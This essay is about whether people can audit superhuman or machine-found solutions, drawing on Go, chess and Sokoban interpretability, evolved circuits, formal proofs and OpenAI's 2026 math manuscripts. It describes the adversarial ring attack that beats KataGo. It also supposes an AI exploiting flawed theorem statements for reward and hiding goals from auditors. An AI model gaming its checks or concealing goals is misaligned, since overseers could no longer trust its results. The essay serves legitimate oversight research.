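Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale. Programs similar to AlphaGo Zero became freely available in 2017, and *Computers and chess masters* summarises several studies of what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until then. It improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Shin and colleagues found that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

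In 2023, Shin and colleagues studied whether Go players had become more original. They judged human moves by comparing them with a superhuman program's choices. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found much more innovation in the openings of games played from 2018 to 2021, and better moves. New moves also became associated with better play once the programs were available.

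Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the moves in human games increasingly agree with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and that the agreement rose steeply after 2017. A player who copies an opening gets a better score from the program whether or not she knows why it works. The Go studies show that people can adopt a superhuman program's choices and play better as a result, but the studies are weaker evidence that people can explain those choices.

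Go programs are also still far stronger than people. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, and no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against it. The 2026 paper *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine-found strategies changing how people solve problems. Players can learn from quick results and as many fresh attempts as they like, which few important plans allow.

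### The ring that KataGo misjudges

By 2022, serious Go players had been studying with superhuman programs for about five years. KataGo was one of the strongest, and anyone could download it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program that reliably beat it. They had this program play a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning.

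In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses so many stones that it loses the game.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. The search didn't average out the errors, because the network makes the same mistake about the ring in one position after another. Nearly all of the ten million evaluations supporting a move could share that error, though a reviewer would have had good reason to trust a move with so much support.

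People could understand this weakness once the program had found it. A skilled Go player who co-wrote the paper learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. He didn't need to understand why those programs played so well the rest of the time. This supports Christiano's view that people can often confirm a flaw they would have struggled to find.

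KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. Researchers retrained an attacking program until it won 65% of its games against a defended version from December 2023. The developers added more positions in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which captured larger rings and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

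The attackers had won more often against the undefended KataGo, so the extra training helped. But each repair dealt with known attacks, and the researchers could still produce new ones. They add that a human could easily play these positions correctly.

An expert who inspected KataGo's ordinary games would have had little chance of discovering the problem, because strong players rarely build such rings against each other. She could also have learned many of KataGo's ideas, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's, without learning that it misjudges rings. Knowing why a system's usual choices are good doesn't reveal where it will fail, so an audit needs a deliberate search for failures, which will probably have to be automated.

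Go makes such a search unusually easy. The attacking program could lose any number of games, and the score always showed whether it had succeeded. To test a plan for rebuilding a city's water supply in the same way, auditors would need a simulation that shows when people would be harmed. If the simulation left out a contaminated well, the attacking program couldn't find that danger in any number of attempts.

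## Can planning be read from inside a neural network?

An auditor who can't predict where a system will fail might still hope to catch each bad plan before the system acts on it. If the system searches with a tree, she can look up which continuations it examined. A network that plans internally leaves no tree, so she would have to read the plan from the network's activity. That means finding where the network holds information about its future actions and showing that this information affects its choice. Researchers have done both in a few small networks. She would also need to know that the network will act on the plan she has read, which has turned out to be a separate problem.

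### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's network is a convenient place to look for planning because it stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. A move's final score depends only on the lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares where those moves land.

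The researchers wanted positions that a player would probably have to solve by looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since those might not require looking ahead, and the ones that the main network got wrong, since they had no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

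The researchers tested this with activation patching, using altered positions that changed the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right move. Overwriting the activity on the third move's landing square, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they overwrote whichever other square mattered most in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

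They also looked at the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The strength of that link is one of about 1.5 million such numbers. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between, so they could help work out what a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers cut the links leading out of that move's landing square in the heads for the type of piece that had moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

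Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues could not describe the procedure it follows and did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so an auditor couldn't assume that the same method would work in a quiet position.

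### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the same network's look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes became less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they did poorly, though still better than probes on a random network. If this is close to the network's limit, as Cruz believes, an auditor examining a bishop retreat that pays off fifteen moves later would not find the line of moves that justifies it, because the network would not contain one. The network might still choose the retreat because it had learned that such positions tend to go well.

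The opponent's replies were also hard to find. Probes could recover some information about the replies, but overwriting the squares where they land had little direct effect on the network's choice. This makes it hard to read a strategy, because a strategy consists mostly of answers to the opponent's replies.

To see whether the network considers more than one line of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave about half the probability to each of two first moves. Overwriting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. However, the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. The same result could appear if the network worked out the two lines separately and compared them only at the end, when it turns its scores into probabilities. Consistent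 with this, the attention head that carries information back from later moves seemed to do so for each line separately.

That head also matters much more in some puzzles than in others, and most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the first three moves all land on different squares, removing any single head makes little difference. Another head appears to play a similar role in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate. An auditor who had learned to read the network's plans in one kind of position might miss them in another.

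### Solutions that never reach the board

Even when the network has found the right move by looking ahead, it may play something else. Elias Sandmann and two colleagues examined such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed the network's activity after each layer directly into the final step that chooses a move, which showed what the network would play if the later layers did nothing. The moves mostly got better from layer to layer, and playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 at the output.

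In some puzzles, though, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. To make sure that the network could follow the winning line, the researchers also required it to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played.

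They then repeated the earlier tests and found that look-ahead worked much as before. A probe could predict the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. In one position with a forced checkmate in two turns, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the single link that carries information back from the third move reduced this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the winning move, but something else outweighed it.

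The researchers suspected that the network generally prefers safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. Using Stockfish's formulas, they found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

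On 10,000 puzzles of all kinds, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. With the change, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover forgotten solutions. Bolder play helps in puzzles because they often require a sacrifice. The experiment still makes it likely that caution caused much of the forgetting, although Sandmann and colleagues can't say exactly how the network implements that caution.

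The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. The network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. The network had probably learned patterns that work in ordinary games and applied them to these puzzles, where they fail.

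An auditor who read the winning sacrifice from a middle layer, and confirmed by intervention that look-ahead supported it, would have predicted the wrong move. In a more dangerous system, she might find a safe plan inside the network and approve it, only for the system to do something else. A network may also have worked out a harmful action that it doesn't take, and a change in its circumstances might trigger that action, as the researchers' change triggered the sacrifices. So she needs to know what else influences the choice, and which influence will determine it.

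In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such influences through the whole network of a newer, stronger version of Leela. They trained replacement parts that split the network's activity into features, most of which are inactive at any moment, and used example positions to work out what many of the features respond to. They then changed the features one at a time to see which affected a given move.

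In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn near White's own king. An auditor would want this sort of diagnosis, but many of the feature labels fit only loosely. One feature seems to respond to checkmate threats by the opponent's queen. When it was active, such a threat was present 67% of the time, but it was active for only 10% of the threats, so an auditor who watched it alone would miss the other 90%. Lin and colleagues think the network spreads one idea over several features.

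### A network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers understand learned planning best in Sokoban, a much simpler game. The player moves around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. She can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level impossible to solve. If boards can be arbitrarily large, solving Sokoban is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, as is the classical planning that Bylander studied.

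*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The network keeps a memory from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Networks of this design solve more levels when they get extra time before they start. That suggests planning, but extra time might also help for other reasons.

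Bush and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, counting the network as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on the result. For every square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether the player would step onto it again, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the visible board instead.

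When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, sometimes with one missing. In some levels, the arrows first showed a tempting but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. The researchers also made the network wait five turns before acting, and during the wait the arrows became better predictions of what it would later do.

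They then edited the plan in levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short route, which the network normally took, or a long one. They wrote the pattern for "never steps here" into the network's memory along the short route, and added the pattern for the first step of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random patterns of the same strength. Edits to send a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The patterns behind the arrows therefore affect what the network does, as well as predicting it.

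### One plan from start to finish

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of this kind builds its plans. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box from that square in a particular direction. An auditor can read these channels without a probe. The researchers could also see from the weights that connect the channels how a number on one square changes the numbers on the squares around it.

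In one of their examples, a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network chooses between them as follows.

1. It detects the box and the target and puts high numbers near both. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" start out about equally strong.
2. One set of weights extends each route by a square at a time in the same direction, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A weaker set lets a route turn a corner, so the network tends to turn only where it can't go straight on.
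3. Negative numbers at walls and targets stop the routes from running through them.
4. On the box's square, "down" and "right" suppress each other. "Down" has a slight built-in advantage, so it grows while "right" fades. By the network's second turn, it has settled on going down first.
5. Other channels pick out the player's own next step and pass it to the output.

If a route runs into an obstacle, the weights that extended it carry negative numbers back along it and erase it, so another route can form. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

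Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the network relies on these channels. When they erased the information that the 59 route-holding channels carried over from earlier turns, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels also changed the player's next step more reliably than using probes like those of Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues think those probes had picked up some channels that merely vary with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a system's actions well while relying partly on by-products of the plan.

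The weights also show what the network is aiming for. Every step slightly reduced its reward during training, but its route channels contain no measure of length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes. They argue that this is a real example of the learned optimisation that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about, with an internal objective that differs slightly from the one in training. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but an auditor who only watched the network play would see it taking short routes and might never discover the difference.

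### Planning, or many shallow rules?

A network could produce some of this evidence without planning. It might have learned thousands of rules such as "with the enemy king in this corner and a rook on that rank, sacrifice the knight". A probe could then predict the rook's move because it usually accompanies the knight sacrifice. Cruz admits that the chess experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Sandmann and colleagues note that other researchers have found something similar in arithmetic, where networks use collections of rough rules instead of a general method.

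The chess evidence is mixed. The network uses the same attention head for the third, fifth and seventh moves of a line, which suggests a method it can apply repeatedly. But it also depends strongly on which squares coincide, which looks more like a set of special cases. Testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, as Cruz suggests, might help settle which of these it has learned.

The case for planning is much stronger in Sokoban, because the weights show how the network extends a route from any square. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened those weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level with 16 times the area of the levels it had trained on. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

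If a system works only by shallow rules, an auditor would have to understand those rules to predict what it will do later. The forgotten puzzles suggest that a network can combine look-ahead with shallow rules, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

Size is another obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and couldn't interpret 21 of them. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied computes 768 numbers for each of 64 squares in each of 15 layers, or about 737,000 for a single position. Automatic methods such as those of Lin and colleagues help, but someone still has to check the labels.

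The researchers also knew what they were looking for. In the chess puzzles, they knew the best line in advance and could test the squares along it. In Sokoban, they could guess that a plan would consist of directions on a grid. A system planning a vaccination programme has no such grid, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the programme can't list which parts of the plan her probes should look for. She could use more flexible probes, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that these can score well by memorising the answers in their training data.

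### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it plans later text without stating the plan, it must do so in its internal activity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that information inside the model about a later word shows planning only if it causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it to lead up to it.

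Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". They tried sentences like this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The researchers also found features inside the models for the planned word. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger raised the probability of "an" in many cases where a model had failed.

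Longer plans were rarer. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", it activated a feature for "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study rhymed properly in about 60% of its couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme inside the model, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to the new ending any better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* (2026) also uses rhymes and reports evidence of internal planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. How much planning researchers find therefore seems to depend partly on how they test for it.

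Other studies also suggest that these plans are short. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or an odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, probes could sometimes detect a rough guess at the answer early on. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that information about future tokens fell sharply with distance, although it became stronger as the model wrote more.

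This is mildly reassuring, since a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write down more of its plan, where people may be able to read it. But these models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in the larger ones. They also point out that models trained by reinforcement learning may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own earlier mistakes. A probe may also find nothing because it was designed to detect the wrong thing.

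These methods would be even harder to apply to a dangerous plan. Hanna and Ameisen could start from a known word, such as "accountant", and trace its causes. A hidden goal might affect a model's advice in many conversations without producing a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader behaviour instead, such as why a model made a particular recommendation. Researchers would first have to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to making that recommendation.

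## Can a solution found by trial and error be audited?

Training produced the plans inside these networks by trial and error, so nobody designed them. Engineers can produce circuits, algorithms and proofs in a similar way. An engineer who designs a bridge by hand can tell a reviewer why she put a beam where she did. But if a program tries a million bridge designs and keeps the one that scores best, the only reason anyone can give for a beam may be that the bridge scored worse without it.

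### Karnofsky's doubts about trial and error

In 2011, Karnofsky thought trial and error had narrow limits. He wrote in emails to Tallinn that it could in theory produce a superhuman chess player even if the programmers knew only the rules and had no deep understanding of how to win, because a computer can use the rules to simulate any number of games. He found it hard to imagine it producing a general intelligence, since that seemed to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world. Programmers would also have to score each change to the system, and he didn't see how they could do that before they understood what general intelligence consists of. Human intelligence did come from trial and error, but over millions of years in the real world.

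Karnofsky added that even in chess, people had mostly written the winning algorithms themselves and run them on fast hardware. AlphaZero changed that in 2017. Developers of more general systems found a way to do without a perfect simulation. They train a language model to predict text that people have written, which gives it a great deal of information about the world, and then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. People still disagree about whether the results count as general intelligence, but trial and error has gone much further than Karnofsky expected. His question about scoring still matters, because trial and error improves only what the score measures.

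### A circuit that nobody designed

An experiment by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex shows what a score can leave out. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used trial and error to arrange the cells of a reconfigurable chip, on which software can change each cell's function and connections. He wanted the circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other.

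A designer would normally time the tones with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and allowed no components outside the chip. He used 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat. So many people thought no arrangement of them could do the job.

A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what the cells did and how they connected. There are more than 10⁵⁴¹ such strings, so the computer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

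1. It generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was roughly the difference between the circuit's average output for the two tones.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering strings from the current set, choosing high scorers more often.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

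None of the first 50 circuits could tell the tones apart. The best one put out a constant five volts and scored slightly above zero only because of electrical noise. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. On the circuit diagram, he crossed out everything that had no path to the output, which left about half the cells and wires. He also had the computer fix cells at a constant value, one after another, and release any cell if fixing it made the circuit worse. This left 32 cells in the working part of the circuit, including a few he had crossed out. One cell sent its own result nowhere, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed that result. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

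An auditor with only the diagram would have dismissed those cells as leftovers. The diagram shows signals passing along wires, but the search tested its designs on a physical chip, where components affect each other in other ways too.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within five degrees of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C, the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone, and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered during the 1 kHz tone. When he loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, with nominally identical cells, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit still mostly worked in all these conditions, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance in the new position.

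Thompson's test could not have revealed this dependence on temperature. Suppose design A works at any temperature and design B works only between 26 and 36 °C. In a laboratory that stays within those limits, both get full marks, so the search doesn't favor A. Repeating the test there any number of times wouldn't distinguish them. Someone has to suspect that temperature matters before thinking to vary it with the light bulb.

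Thompson proposed scoring each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. He wasn't certain that this would work, since nobody can test a circuit under every combination of conditions.

Thompson explained that engineers usually break a circuit into parts they can understand separately and restrict how the parts affect one another. These restrictions make a design easier to audit, but they rule out efficient designs. Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

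Engineers who later studied the circuit couldn't fully explain how it worked, but they learned something useful about its reliability. They could detect no activity in it while the input was high, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The engineers guessed that a small charge was building up somewhere, but couldn't confirm it. They established that every high input reset the circuit's logic to the same state, so it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation. For someone who wanted to use the circuit, knowing this might be more useful than an explanation of the timing.

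### Chips that their designers don't understand

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses AI to design chips for wireless communication. Engineers usually adapt circuits they know to new requirements, which Sengupta says limits them to what people can imagine. His group starts from the requirements and works backwards to a design (Princeton University, 2025). The resulting layouts are often unintuitive but outperform traditional chips.

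According to Live Science, the AI treats a chip as a single object instead of a collection of standard elements. Sengupta said the structures "look randomly shaped" and that humans "cannot really understand them". The chips his team manufactured performed better than existing designs.

The designers understand what they asked for and can measure whether a finished chip delivers it. But without knowing what each part of the layout contributes, they will find it harder to predict how the chip behaves in conditions they haven't measured. This may be acceptable for a phone, because the manufacturer can test thousands of samples at high and low temperatures, and a failure means a dropped call. A pacemaker that relied on such a chip would need tests under many more conditions, and the testers would have to identify all of them.

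### Checking a method with algebra

Other machine-found solutions don't need a list of conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, a computer scores the new versions, and the models then propose changes to the best ones. It led to a new way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and the new one takes 48. The saving can add up because a program can use the method repeatedly on blocks of a much larger matrix.

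People can check the new method without knowing why it works. Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices has the same form and is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). By definition, the top right number of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method gets it from two products,

P = a(f − h) and Q = (a + b)h

and adds them together:

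P + Q = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

The ah terms cancel, leaving af + bh, so this part of the method is correct. It saves no multiplications by itself, since calculating af + bh directly also takes two. But the method reuses P and Q in other parts of the answer, so it needs seven multiplications in total instead of eight.

The reader doesn't have to know how Strassen thought of P and Q. Once she has checked the other three numbers in the same way, she knows that the method works for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices. She would learn less by trying it on examples. If a misprint changed Q to (a + 2b)h, the result would be af + 2bh, and she would miss the mistake in any example where b is 0.

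Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices gives 16 numbers. There are 256 ways to multiply a number from the first matrix by a number from the second. For each of the 16 results, four of these products should appear exactly once and the other 252 should cancel. A computer can check all 4,096 totals in a fraction of a second. The check works equally well whether the method was found by a mathematician or by a program that nobody understands. It doesn't show that the method is faster in practice, because computers also spend time adding numbers and moving them around in memory.

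### What a formal proof guarantees

Most theorems need a longer argument, but a computer can check that too if somebody writes it as a formal proof. Lean, a language for writing such proofs, works roughly this way.

1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean, along with the definitions it depends on.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. Each step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules.
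3. A small checking program, the kernel, examines every step and rejects the proof if one of them doesn't follow.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel or the computer has a fault. People writing a proof can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, so readers have to check that no "sorry" remains. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript on ten long-standing problems, with formal proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten proofs contained such a gap.

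The kernel can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could then give a valid formal proof that the misstated theorem is false, and the kernel would accept it. Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. For example, any statement about all numbers greater than 10 and less than 5 is true, because there are no such numbers.

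Trial and error can make these mistakes more serious. If training rewards a system whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the system may learn to look for flaws in the statement, since exploiting a flaw is often easier than finding a real solution. Only an expert is likely to notice such flaws, because even a short theorem may depend on dozens of definitions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

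The results with formal proofs fall under Yudkowsky's exception for machine-readable mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have one, according to OpenAI's repository. A company representative had said earlier that OpenAI released about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting.

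OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error, meaning a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. The kernel of Lean, a proof assistant, would have rejected the faulty step. Fakti.bg says that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

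Formalising the rest might not take long by the standards of human mathematics. A month earlier, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first.

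Without formal proofs, people have to check the manuscripts themselves. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need almost 14 years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

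Poor writing makes a solution harder to audit. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. It also reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the release, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", though that verdict needs checking as much as the paper does. A formal proof would at least let mathematicians find out whether an unintelligible paper's theorem is true. Without one, they have to make sense of the text first.

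Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, a reader can't check the formal statement against a question that a person had asked, so she has to work out from the definitions what the theorem means, and then whether it is interesting.

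### When the requirements are complete

A *specification* states what a solution has to do. The definition of matrix multiplication is a complete specification because it covers every case, so a method that satisfies it can't give a wrong answer. Thompson's score was incomplete because it left out temperature. The formal statement of a theorem is complete but can be the wrong statement. People can safely accept a machine-found solution without an explanation if the specification is complete and correct, and if they can check the solution against it. Some chess strategies are too long to check, even though their specification is complete and correct.

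Many practical problems have specifications that are good but incomplete. Suppose a hospital uses a search program to arrange its nurses' shifts for a year. Every ward must have at least four nurses at all times, and nobody may work more than 48 hours a week. A computer can check the finished schedule against these rules in a second, and nobody needs to know why a particular nurse works on Tuesdays. But the schedule may leave the children's ward with four newly qualified nurses on Christmas night. The head nurse would notice this because she knows what the first rule is for. She can add a rule about experience and run the program again, though she can't be sure that nothing else is missing.

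The program may also produce such schedules more often than a careless person would. If experienced nurses take the most leave at Christmas, schedules without them satisfy the written rules more easily, so the program will find those schedules sooner. The harder it searches for a schedule that meets every written rule, the more it may violate requirements that nobody wrote down.

Nobody can list in advance every kind of harm that a plan acting on the wider world might cause. Scoring the side effects by computer would require something close to Karnofsky's perfect simulation and a correct measure of harm. People can still write complete specifications for some parts of a plan. If the plan includes a new pumping station, engineers might formally prove that the controller never lets the pressure exceed a safe limit, provided their model of the pumps is accurate. Somebody would still have to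 judge whether the town should build the station there.

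## Do reviewers catch bad answers in practice?

No computer can check whether a town should build a pumping station, so a person has to judge the advice, which may come from a system that knows far more about the subject than they do. Researchers have tested how well people do this by asking people, or weaker AI models, to judge work that the judges probably couldn't have produced, and then comparing the verdicts with the truth.

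### Chess with dishonest advisers

The trial closest to auditing a chess engine is *Deception Chess*, an experiment that members of the forum LessWrong ran on themselves. A weak player faces a computer opponent that should normally beat him. Three stronger players advise him on his moves, but two of them want him to lose, and he doesn't know which two. The advisers stand in for AI systems that offer a person conflicting plans.

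In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, his advisers about 1500 to 1600, and the computer perhaps 1200 to 1300. Alex won in two and a half hours. He said afterwards that he found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones, as Christiano would expect.

Alex was worse at judging the advisers. At the end he gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. This liar had invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a move that all three advisers believed was best. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. The liar had planned to win Alex's trust and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first.

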